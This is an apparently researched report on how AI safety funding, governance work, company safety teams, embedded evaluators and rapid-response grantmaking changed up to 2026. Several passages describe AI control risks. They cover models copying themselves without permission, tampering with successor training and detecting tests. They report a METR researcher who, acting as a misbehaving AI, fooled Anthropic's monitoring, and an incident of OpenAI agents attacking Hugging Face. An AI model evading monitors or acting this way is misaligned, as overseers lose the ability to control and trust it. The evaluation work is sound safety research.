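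The governance team opened its first public call for proposals in July 2024, as *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* (2024) records. The call, which Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* sets out in full, covered six subjects:

- technical tools for governance, such as ways to monitor computing power
- government policy
- the policies of AI companies
- international agreements
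- law
- strategic analysis

The funder listed takeoff speed under strategic analysis, as a topic applicants could ask for money to study, but did not give it as a reason for offering the money. Its reason was that AI could "soon" cause catastrophic harm, with the next 15 years as the example. Fifteen years from July 2024 is 2039, so even a forecaster who thought transformative AI was more than a decade away could have supported the call. The funder was also cautious about size, usually preferring to start a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year and generally discouraging proposals for new organizations with broad aims.

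The call closed in January 2026. Coefficient Giving expected its governance giving to keep growing that year but wanted staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. The head of the governance team had already begun doing this, advertising in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* for recruiters who would headhunt people to start new projects. The funder was making the same change across all its causes, including those unrelated to AI, so it may not have been a response to expectations about AI takeoff, though a grantmaker who expects events to move quickly has a good reason to stop waiting for applications.

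### How much money governance received

Coefficient Giving's published totals for its wider AI work don't show governance's share of grants, so it is impossible to tell whether that share rose.

Epoch AI's $68 million renewal is also hard to classify. It came from two governance grantmakers, but Epoch mostly collects data on AI progress, and McAleese lists it under both technical and non-technical work. The published total either includes the renewal, and so already contains some governance money, or omits it and understates how much the funder's AI work has grown.

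In October 2025 Coefficient Giving's governance team had eleven people and aimed to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year over the coming years, according to the job advertisement *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*. Even $200 million a year would be more than the $157 million that went to technical safety in 2025. The team might fall short of this goal because, according to the advertisement, staff capacity was the "primary constraint" on its plans for American policy. A new adviser who focused on grants would be responsible for $10 million to $30 million in the first year.

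Individual grants did become large. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, about $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That is nearly 29 times what the Wilson Center received for an earlier two-year period, though the older grant paid for a series of seminars and the newer one supports a whole organization.

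GovAI has the best public record of growth among the grantees. The table combines its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Full-time staff at year end | Three-month fellows | Fellowship applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.9 | About 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 6.1 | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 11.9 | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

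Spending tripled in two years while staff doubled. Part of the difference comes from the larger fellowship programme, and part from the cost of moving from Oxford to a new office in London.

The applications show that a shortage of money and places held governance back more than a shortage of interested people. There were about 28 applicants for each fellowship in 2023 and about 220 in 2025, even though GovAI had more than tripled the number of places. Applying takes little effort, and many of the 18,000 applicants were probably never serious candidates. But GovAI also noticed more mid- and late-career people from other fields trying to move into governance. About 60% of its former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. That is good evidence of demand from employers, and it makes the shortage of grantmakers look more harmful.

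### The opening of 2023

McAleese's data show non-technical staff growing faster from around 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that treated AI as a possible threat to human survival. Late that year, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, where 28 countries discussed risks that included losing control of AI, and President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The European Union was also finishing its AI Act, which it had begun before ChatGPT's release.

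Forecasts had changed too. Cotra had moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 in August 2022, and Davidson's takeoff model appeared in 2023. The timing fits both explanations, so the reasons people gave at the time matter more.

Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in its report on 2023 that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could have transformative effects. Governments and companies now felt they had to act, but did not know what to do and could not hire enough people who did. GovAI responded to much greater demand for its advice by writing memos for British officials, lending staff to a government department and doubling its fellowship. It described 2023 as the moment it had spent years preparing for, which suggests that its own expectations about AI had changed little.

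Berger likewise said that one reason to spend more on catastrophic risks was the policy work that interest in ChatGPT had made possible. He did not connect his own changed expectations about AI to governance in particular.

Grantees could not expand in response to this opening until their funders made new commitments. In spring 2024, GovAI was about to receive a commitment from Open Philanthropy that would cover most of its costs for the next two years, with room to grow. Its hiring in 2024 and 2025 therefore depended on a funding decision whose case had built up during 2023. Much of the money for its 2025 growth had been in place for a year, so its spending alone doesn't show that the growth was a response to 2025 arguments about fast takeoff.

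### The setback of 2024

In the review of 2024, Berger described less political interest in AI safety policy than the year before. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing a model. The US Senate's 2023 forums on AI led to no meaningful legislation. Opponents of safety regulation had organized an effective lobby. In early 2025, the French government renamed the next safety summit the AI Action Summit and gave safety little attention.

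Berger had not expected such strong opposition and wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching. The original version of the California bill had mobilized at least some thoughtful opponents.

Advocates and their donors came under closer scrutiny too. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, defending the law that lets the government bring in academics. A funder of AI policy work is easy to criticize when its main donor owns part of an AI company. The newspaper also reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his roughly $500 million stake in Anthropic to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

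Berger contrasted the disappointing year in policy with increasingly fruitful technical research, and technical safety grants then grew faster than the rest of the funder's AI spending in 2025. Berger attributed the technical expansion to better experiments and never called it a substitute for policy work. The governance team was also trying to grow at the time, so the faster growth in technical grants does not show that money left governance for technical research.

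The order of events is evidence that changing takeoff expectations were not the main cause. Whether a faster takeoff should increase or decrease governance funding, nobody explained the changes of 2024 and 2025 by citing takeoff speed. The explanations were about which laws could pass, what people could learn from experiments and whom the funder could hire.

GovAI kept growing through the setback, which limits how much politics can explain. It had never depended on Washington alone, so it could expand even as American policymakers lost interest. Its researchers spent comparatively little time with those policymakers in 2024, and worked with British officials, the European Union and AI companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks. Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, helped lead the drafting of the European code of practice for the most capable general-purpose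 models.

### Washington after the setback

If governance money simply followed political openings, funders should have retreated from Washington after 2024. Coefficient Giving hired for it instead.

Coefficient Giving's policy adviser Melanie Harris arrived in April 2025 after more than seven years in the US government, including the Department of Defense (Coefficient Giving, *Melanie Harris*). Two senior advisers, Zachary Atran and Pavan Chima, followed in spring 2026. Atran is a former aide to the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu (Coefficient Giving, *Zachary Atran*), and Chima is a former British diplomat who had worked on AI policy at Amazon (Coefficient Giving, *Pavan Chima*). The October 2025 advertisement had promised offers by early January, so the decision to expand came well before forecasters shortened their timelines in April 2026.

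In July 2026 Coefficient Giving appointed Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on science funding, skilled immigration and AI. According to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), the job covers American AI policy, government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which backs causes such as housing and faster innovation. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run all AI governance work, including American policy, kept the international work.

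Watney justified the work by arguing that AI may be the most consequential technological change in modern history and that handling it well will take institutions, many of which don't exist yet. He added that almost every policy goal, from housing to energy, depends on more capable institutions. He didn't mention when transformative AI might arrive or how fast takeoff might be. Someone who expected AI to remake the economy gradually over thirty years could give the same reasons.

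The new team is also planning for the long term. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, seeks people who can build bipartisan support for AI governance that "survives changes in power". The next change of president will come in January 2029 at the earliest, and a grantmaker confident of a takeoff in 2027 would care much more about the officials already in office. But the advertisement also promises faster approval and tens of millions of dollars a year for each grantmaker to distribute. Building long-lasting institutions while spending quickly makes sense for a funder that has much more money and doesn't know when it will need those institutions.

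In 2025, Coefficient Giving set up a separate team to plan for transformative AI within a few years. It describes its other AI teams, including governance, as hedging across different timelines, so a rise in governance grants would be a poor measure of how seriously the organization took a fast takeoff.

### Advocacy money outside the databases

Grant databases probably miss a growing part of the money spent on AI politics. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview's appeal for its Emerging Challenges Fund, lists US policy advocacy among the underfunded priorities that Longview's AI team supported in 2025. Longview gives no figure for advocacy, and much of its money comes from private donors whose gifts don't appear in Coefficient Giving's records.

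Election spending is even harder to see in grant databases. Campaign committees report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but American nonprofits that lobby often don't have to name theirs publicly. If a donor gave $5 million to policy research in 2024 and the same amount to a lobbying group in 2026, a grant database would make it look as if the donor had stopped funding governance, when the donor had only become more impatient for results.

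This gap matters most for the takeoff question because someone who expects a fast takeoff has a strong reason to prefer campaigns for laws now over research that might influence laws later. Campaigns are therefore the part of the governance field most likely to follow takeoff expectations, and they have the worst records.

GovAI's plans for 2026 contain one of the few explicit links between governance research and takeoff. GovAI intends to study the effects of automating AI research, which a software intelligence explosion depends on. This is one of four new research areas, along with society's resilience to harm from AI, governments' own use of AI, and economic growth. GovAI expects its research team to grow by 25 to 50% during the year to cover all four.

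## Did safety work move inside AI companies?

Forethought's argument for doing safety work inside AI companies is that, if timelines are short, one of today's leading companies will probably be the one to automate AI research. Anyone who came to believe this after 2022 had a reason to leave a university or nonprofit for a company. The companies almost certainly employ more safety staff than they did in 2020. It is harder to show that they now employ a larger share of the safety field, or that safety staff make up a larger share of their employees.

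### Counting the safety teams

The available headcounts come mostly from outsiders and former employees.

| Date | Company | Safety staff | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | OpenAI | About 30 | People working on long-term AGI safety |
| August 2024 | OpenAI | About 16 | The same group after resignations |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 15 | Full-time technical safety teams |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 30 | Full-time technical safety teams |
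| 2025 | Anthropic | 40 | Full-time technical safety teams |
| 2025 | Meta | 5 | Full-time technical safety teams |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | About 200 | Safety-oriented roles |
| March 2026 | xAI | 2 or 3 | Safety-oriented roles |
| March 2026 | Four companies together | About 373 | Safety-oriented roles |

The 2024 figures are estimates by Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. Goldman reported them for Fortune in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The 2025 figures are from McAleese's list. The 2026 figures are from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the people making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The website Mentat gives the numbers behind the remark.

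Estimates of OpenAI's safety staff rose from 15 to about 200 in roughly six months, but hiring can't explain most of the increase. McAleese's count of 15 covered only teams that work on safety full-time, and one reader thought his figure for Google DeepMind was at least ten too low. Olson's figure of about 200 was a rough estimate of safety-oriented roles, which could include people who stop ChatGPT from giving harmful answers today. McAleese's count is closer to Kokotajlo's 16, and both seem to describe long-term safety research. If so, OpenAI's long-term safety research staff had not recovered a year after the resignations.

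The companies' share of the field depends just as heavily on the definition. The four companies on McAleese's technical list account for 90 of its 620 active FTEs, or about 15%. Replacing those 90 with Olson's 373 raises the share to roughly 41%. Nobody has applied either definition to an earlier year, so there is no trend to compare with the forecasts.

### A share of a much larger company

OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so Kokotajlo's figure of 30 people was about 4% of the company. *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (Intelligibberish, 2026) puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 in March 2026. Olson's figure of 200 is nearly seven times Kokotajlo's, but still slightly over 4% of the company. If Olson's figure includes people who work on the safety of current products, the share working on long-term risks has probably fallen. Across Olson's four companies,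 safety roles made up 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

OpenAI also planned to have about 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. To keep the same share of safety staff, it would need about 355 of them, which means adding 155 in nine months. The company grew from about 300 people in 2021 to 3,000 in 2025, or 78% a year, while technical safety staff across the field grew about 21% a year. At those rates, safety researchers can become a smaller share of a company's staff even if it actively recruits them.

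A fall in safety's share of staff does not necessarily mean that safety is losing ground in research, because AI companies have been hiring many salespeople. According to Epoch AI, sales and related roles rose within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Job postings show hiring plans, and one posting may lead to ten hires or none. Still, if a company of 1,000 people with 40 safety researchers hires 1,000 salespeople, its safety share falls from 4% to 2% without any researchers leaving. The ratio of safety staff to other researchers would be more useful, but it cannot be calculated from the available counts.

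### The rise and fall of Superalignment

Headcounts are weak evidence of why a company sets up a safety team, but OpenAI gave its reasons in July 2023, when it announced a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that such superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and might lead to human extinction. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team, which had four years to solve the main technical problems.

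OpenAI's stated reason was a timeline, but it added in a footnote that it was very uncertain how fast the technology would develop over the next few years, and had therefore aimed at superintelligence instead of the easier target of AGI. A company that doesn't know how much time it will have between the two has good reason to prepare for superintelligence from the start.

The plan itself depended on automating research. Today's training methods rely on people judging a model's answers, and people will not be able to judge answers they don't understand. OpenAI therefore wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it on huge amounts of computing power. The team would have to do three things to trust this automated researcher:

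- train it, using other AI systems to help people evaluate work that is hard to check
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of it in the model's internal workings
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, and confirm that the tests catch them

If this worked, safety research could speed up along with the rest of AI research, which is what someone expecting a software-driven takeoff would want. The approach also made computing power at least as important as staff. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike as saying this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total.

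The new team brought few new people into the company at first. Most of OpenAI's existing alignment team transferred to it, according to Leike. OpenAI also urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch fields, so the team might have enlarged the safety field without hiring anyone away from a nonprofit.

OpenAI never delivered the 20% of its computing power that it had promised the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it had received nowhere near that share. The New Yorker later put the share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. OpenAI reviewed the team's compute budget every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between reviews.

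The promise was vague enough to make this easy. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The 20% also applied to compute secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI had 100,000 chips that month and a million in 2027, the promised 20,000 would fall from 20% of its chips to 2%.

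In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Five of Kahn's sources thought the team's compute shortage worsened afterward because nobody left on the team had enough influence to argue for its share. Another disagreed and believed the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

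The team published research, including an experiment in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. It had lasted less than eleven months of its planned four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they wanted tight feedback and rigorous testing. Kahn interpreted this as a move toward testing models in development and away from theory about future ones.

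None of this happened because OpenAI had decided that superintelligence was further off. The forecast behind the team looks more plausible now than it did in 2023. The team's four years would have ended in July 2027, and the AI Futures Project currently expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in that year. The forecast led OpenAI to create the team, but it didn't entitle the team to chips that other parts of the company also wanted.

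The expectation that AGI was near may even have driven people away. Kokotajlo could not speak for everyone who resigned from OpenAI, but suspected they shared a belief that the company was fairly close to AGI and unready for it. Whether that expectation leads someone to join a company or leave it can depend on whether they trust its leaders. OpenAI told Fortune in response that it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo also acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar work on other teams, so some of the research continued after the team was disbanded.

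Intelligibberish reports that OpenAI also disbanded a smaller successor, the seven-person Mission Alignment team, in February 2026 after 16 months, and made its leader "chief futurist". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in the same month, safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned within about a week.

### Where trainees and senior people went

Training programmes offer a rough measure of where newcomers choose to work. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, looked up its former fellows online in 2025. Of those still working on safety, about a third were at nonprofits and a little over a quarter were at companies, including small safety startups as well as the large developers. Most of the others were independent or academic researchers, and about 6% worked for governments.

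That puts most MATS graduates outside companies. The number who join companies can still rise steeply because the cohorts have grown so much. If 80% stay in safety and 27% of those join companies, about one person from the first cohort of five would join a company, compared with about 22 from a recent cohort of 100. That increase could happen without any change in preferences, and data from a single point in time can't show whether preferences changed as well.

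Senior people have explained their reasons more clearly. Karnofsky took leave from Open Philanthropy in March 2023 to work on AI safety directly, partly because he thought transformative AI might come soon. He joined Anthropic in early 2025. His move fits the pattern of people joining AI companies as they come to expect transformative AI sooner, but he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his choice of employer is a poor guide to anyone else's.

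The other two people who did most to shape Open Philanthropy's published forecasts were Cotra, who joined METR, an evaluator, and Davidson, who joined Forethought, a research nonprofit. All three took short timelines or fast takeoff seriously, but only one joined an AI company.

Leike joined OpenAI because he thought it would be "the best place in the world" for alignment research, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Within weeks of resigning, he joined Anthropic to do similar work, and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman followed in August 2024. Counting their resignations from OpenAI as losses to company safety work would be wrong, because both moved to another AI company.

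### Outsiders with company laptops

In 2026 some evaluators moved inside AI companies without becoming employees. OpenAI had already been giving independent groups early versions of its models to test since GPT-4. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American safety institutes as testers. These groups received both early versions of its o3 model and the release candidates.

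Evaluators came to think this wasn't enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. A model might set up copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Safety also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which a tester who sees only the model cannot judge. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested.

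METR tried a deeper form of access early in the year. It examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, and METR concluded that current models would find the same trick very hard.

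In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to permanent "employee-like" access for outside evaluators. Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices |
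| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert human control |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | The internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The two evaluator teams whose size is public have twelve people in total, compared with Olson's figure of 373 inside the companies. What the evaluators can see matters more than their number.

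Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Independent evaluators can examine that information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can redact sensitive details, and it redacted most of the key evidence in METR's November report.

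OpenAI sets tighter terms for its embedded evaluators. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four evaluators in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access" for its team. The team can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. Transluce, a nonprofit, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access.

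Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This is the most serious restriction for anyone worried about a fast takeoff, because the first AI systems to automate AI research would probably work inside the company well before the public could use them. The two organizations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

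Critics thought OpenAI had broken its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She pointed out that no evaluator could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's pledge.

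Anthropic's programme also has sceptics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written a month before METR's staff moved in, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties could not legally audit a client, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. Working inside a company gives outside evaluators more information, but it may make their judgment less independent.

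### Forecasts, access and pay

Amodei linked embedded evaluators to the speed of AI progress more explicitly than almost any funder has linked a grant to it. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he called them "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises by companies to slow down. Someone who expected years of gradual progress after human-level AI would see less need for such promises. The commitment to embedded evaluators came before that autumn's measurements of faster research, so those measurements can't have prompted it.

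Companies also faced other pressures to bring in outside evaluators. Altman made his promise after details emerged of an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and OpenAI later signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. The accord came after Amodei's commitment, so it can explain the later announcements better than the original decision. Incidents and political pressure could well have led OpenAI to bring in evaluators even if nobody had changed their mind about takeoff.

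Access is the best-supported reason for the evaluators' own choices. They asked for it publicly, explained what they couldn't learn from outside, and objected when OpenAI offered less than they wanted. Pay explains little about these choices, since Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, and Anthropic expects its evaluators to hold no shares in the company they examine.

Pay is harder to rule out as a motive for permanent employees, because the companies with the best models usually also offer the best salaries. The departures from OpenAI help a little to separate pay from the wish to work on those models. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticized it, and staff who refused to sign could also lose their shares. Altman apologized for the terms and promised to change them. Some people left despite the risk to their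 shares, so money was not decisive for them. Others spoke to Kahn only anonymously, partly because they feared losing their shares, which suggests that pay also helps to keep worried employees from leaving or speaking out.

Access doesn't fully explain employment either. Superalignment's members worked at a leading AI company and still couldn't get enough chips for their more ambitious ideas. A nonprofit can offer a different kind of access. METR studied internal models at four companies in early 2026, while an employee would normally see only one company's. In the same months, METR hired researchers from top doctoral programmes and reported strong interest from candidates. For a researcher who wants to know how close the whole industry is to automating its own work, METR may offer a better view than any single company.

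## Was rapid-response capacity built?

METR could examine models at four companies in early 2026 because it already had experienced staff and the companies had agreed to give it access. In a takeoff lasting months, safety groups would need both, plus a funder able to pay within days. Funders have become much faster at paying since 2022, but they have spent very little on standing emergency teams. When a serious incident occurred in July 2026, researchers with other jobs investigated it.

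### Fast money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant rounds take months, so it offers speculation grants for projects that can't wait (*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, SFF, 2025). About 40 volunteer speculators each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Any one of them can approve a grant alone, in principle within a week of the request, though the fund promises no deadline. Tallinn funds their combined budget, which has grown from $4 million at the start to about $20 million.

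A speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how the fund's assessors later value the speculator's grants. Suppose Maya has $400,000 and gives a research group $60,000 in March. In the autumn the assessors consider the same group for the main round. If they recommend $100,000, the group gets another $40,000. If they recommend only $30,000, it keeps the $60,000 and gets nothing more. The assessors also value Maya's grant by comparing the good it did with the best use of money in the round. If they value it at $40,000, and Tallinn has set aside twice the assessed value of all speculation grants to refill budgets, Maya gets $80,000 back and has $420,000 to give.

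This system rewards Maya for predicting early what a slower process will approve. That suits a group that has to pay salaries before the autumn. The reward would guide her less well in an emergency lasting a few weeks, because the assessors might not meet until it was over.

Many speculation grants may not be urgent, because winning one is the way to guarantee a place in the next main round. More than 95% of the applications assessed in past rounds had one, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* advertised the grants to the effective altruism movement after numerous organizations had emailed the fund to ask for faster money, and it did not mention takeoff as a reason.

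Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, gives grant budgets to people with other jobs, much as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Manifund can complete a grant in days. Its appeal for 2026, *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, argues that foundations can't hire and train full-time grantmakers quickly enough to keep up with the money entering the field.

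Manifund is proudest of its regrantors' $143,000 grant to Timaeus, a new research group, in August 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It took three years to see that the regrantors had chosen well, so a fast decision is not evidence that the donor expects a fast takeoff.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was closer to a fund for sudden opportunities from the start. JueYan Zhang, a former investment manager, started it in September 2023 with money from several donors. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes it as structured to act quickly on new opportunities in governance, technical research and testing. An older profile, Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, lists more than $10 million raised. The fund now reports raising more than $30 million and making more than 150 grants.

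Roughly one person runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund. It has no open application and publishes no decision times, so outsiders cannot check how quickly it decides. The funder bulletin's guesses for its giving are about $15 million in 2025 and $40 million in 2026, while another estimate for 2026 is $25 million. Some of the money has gone to the British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, a pooled research fund of over £27 million, which is not really an emergency measure.

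Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, helps many donors share the cost of grants. Donors rank the evaluators they trust, and evaluators rank projects. Donors who want to back the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Habryka's organization had tried a quick round in 2023, when *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* offered some applicants an answer within 14 days and the rest an answer within 60.

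The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, announced plans for a round every three months and estimated that the first would distribute $15–25 million. Lightcone now expects that round to distribute about $45 million. Applications closed in late August, with recommendations due two months later, and donors then have up to two more months to pay. A group could therefore wait four months after the deadline for its money, as long as the whole takeoff that the imaginary forecaster Ines expected. Donors can also join or leave a round without committing anything in advance, so the platform holds no reserve.

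It does have a quicker route, in which donors can give budgets to invited grantors, who pay projects immediately and recover the money if those projects win funding in the next round. Lightcone now aims for monthly rounds, and Habryka hopes to reach that pace in early 2027 and to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

Coefficient Giving's own approvals matter more than any of these schemes because it has far more money. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation about it. That is about twice what Manifund's regrantors have given in total. But Coefficient Giving was eager to support the institute, and applicants to its open calls for training programmes and events may wait up to three months.

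Decision times differ between two smaller programmes. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, began making small grants at scale in 2026 and had made more than 1,200 by November. In August, EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which takes longer than BlueDot to make decisions.

| Programme | Amount | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation grants | About $20 million in budgets | From one week, no fixed limit |
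| Manifund regranting | $2 million in 2025 | Days |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 each | 5 days on average |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million in 2025 | Not published |
| Lightcone Commons | About $45 million in the first round | About 2 months after the deadline |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $4 million expected in 2026 | 6–8 weeks |
| Coefficient Giving, open calls | – | Up to 3 months |
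| Coefficient Giving, mathematics institute | $10 million | 12 days |

The programmes that specialize in speed are a small part of AI safety funding, and their share has not grown. For 2025, the speculators' budgets, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and all of Manifund's giving come to about $41 million, or 7% of the roughly $570 million in the bulletin's November figures. The 2026 sum, which also includes BlueDot and Lightcone Commons, is about $124 million, also 7% of an expected $1.85 billion. Both sums are probably too high, since speculators don't have to spend their whole budgets each year and some money passes through two funds and is counted twice. Funding for these programmes roughly tripled, as did the rest of AI safety funding. If funders had come to fear a sudden takeoff, money for emergencies should have grown faster than the rest.

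Coefficient Giving's faster approvals don't fill that gap, because it introduced them to give away more money. It wrote that shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more grants and save grantees from waiting, and that staff time was still the main limit on its work. It connected the general urgency to shorter timelines. None of these funders justified its speed by how long takeoff would last. A grantmaker who can approve $10 million in 12 days would still be very useful in a four-month takeoff if somebody was ready to use the money.

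### Standing teams

Gavin Leech (under the pseudonym "technicalities") and Jan Kulveit proposed an Active Longtermist Emergency Response Team, or ALERT, in April 2022. (Longtermists are mainly concerned with humanity's long-run future.) Their post, *Case for emergency response teams* (technicalities and Kulveit, 2022), called for 30 to 50 reservists, each with a more than 90% chance of being able to drop other work at two days' notice. A dormant organization with legal papers in order and cash in its account would hire them when a clearly defined threshold was crossed. Permanent staff would watch for trouble, and the team would practise together for one or two weeks a year.

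The idea came out of the COVID-19 pandemic. Kulveit had helped launch a research and policy effort that was short of project managers. According to the post, it would have worked much better if its members had trained together beforehand. The post's clearest examples of emergencies suited to such a team were a pandemic and a massive geomagnetic storm. That October, a commenter asked what the team would do about AI and argued that nobody had a good idea.

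By then ALERT had seed funding, a board and 50 candidate reservists, and was well on the way to hiring a director, but it never became a working team. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who revived the idea about a year later, wrote in Manifund's *ALERT* that a series of people had taken it up and each had given up. They had also failed to get a large budget, which Sempere thought required the trust of big funders who are slow to give it. One of Sempere's donors remembered Open Philanthropy hesitating over such projects because it wanted an exceptionally strong leader, but warned that the memory might be wrong. FTX collapsed a month after the October update, which may have made fundraising harder, though Sempere doesn't mention it.

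Nuño Sempere recounts in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* that he wanted a cheaper and more casual version of an earlier project with reservists, and asked a few people for $20,000 to $50,000 each. The old project pointed its reservists to a new sign-up form, but most were lost in the move. The new group, Sentinel, recruited a reserve team of nine, and part of it convened when Iran attacked Israel. Sentinel's forecasters had warned of the attack a week ahead and again the day before, but the reservists took no action. Sempere was much more confident of detecting a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in advance than of being able to do anything about it.

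Sentinel then grew mainly as a forecasting group. In November 2025, according to Rai Sur and Sempere (2025), in *Sentinel*, it was spending about $300,000 a year and had five part-time forecasters. It had raised $700,000 of a $1.6 million budget and had cut back emergency response for lack of money. Its unfunded plans included:

- $150,000 a year for a head of emergency response
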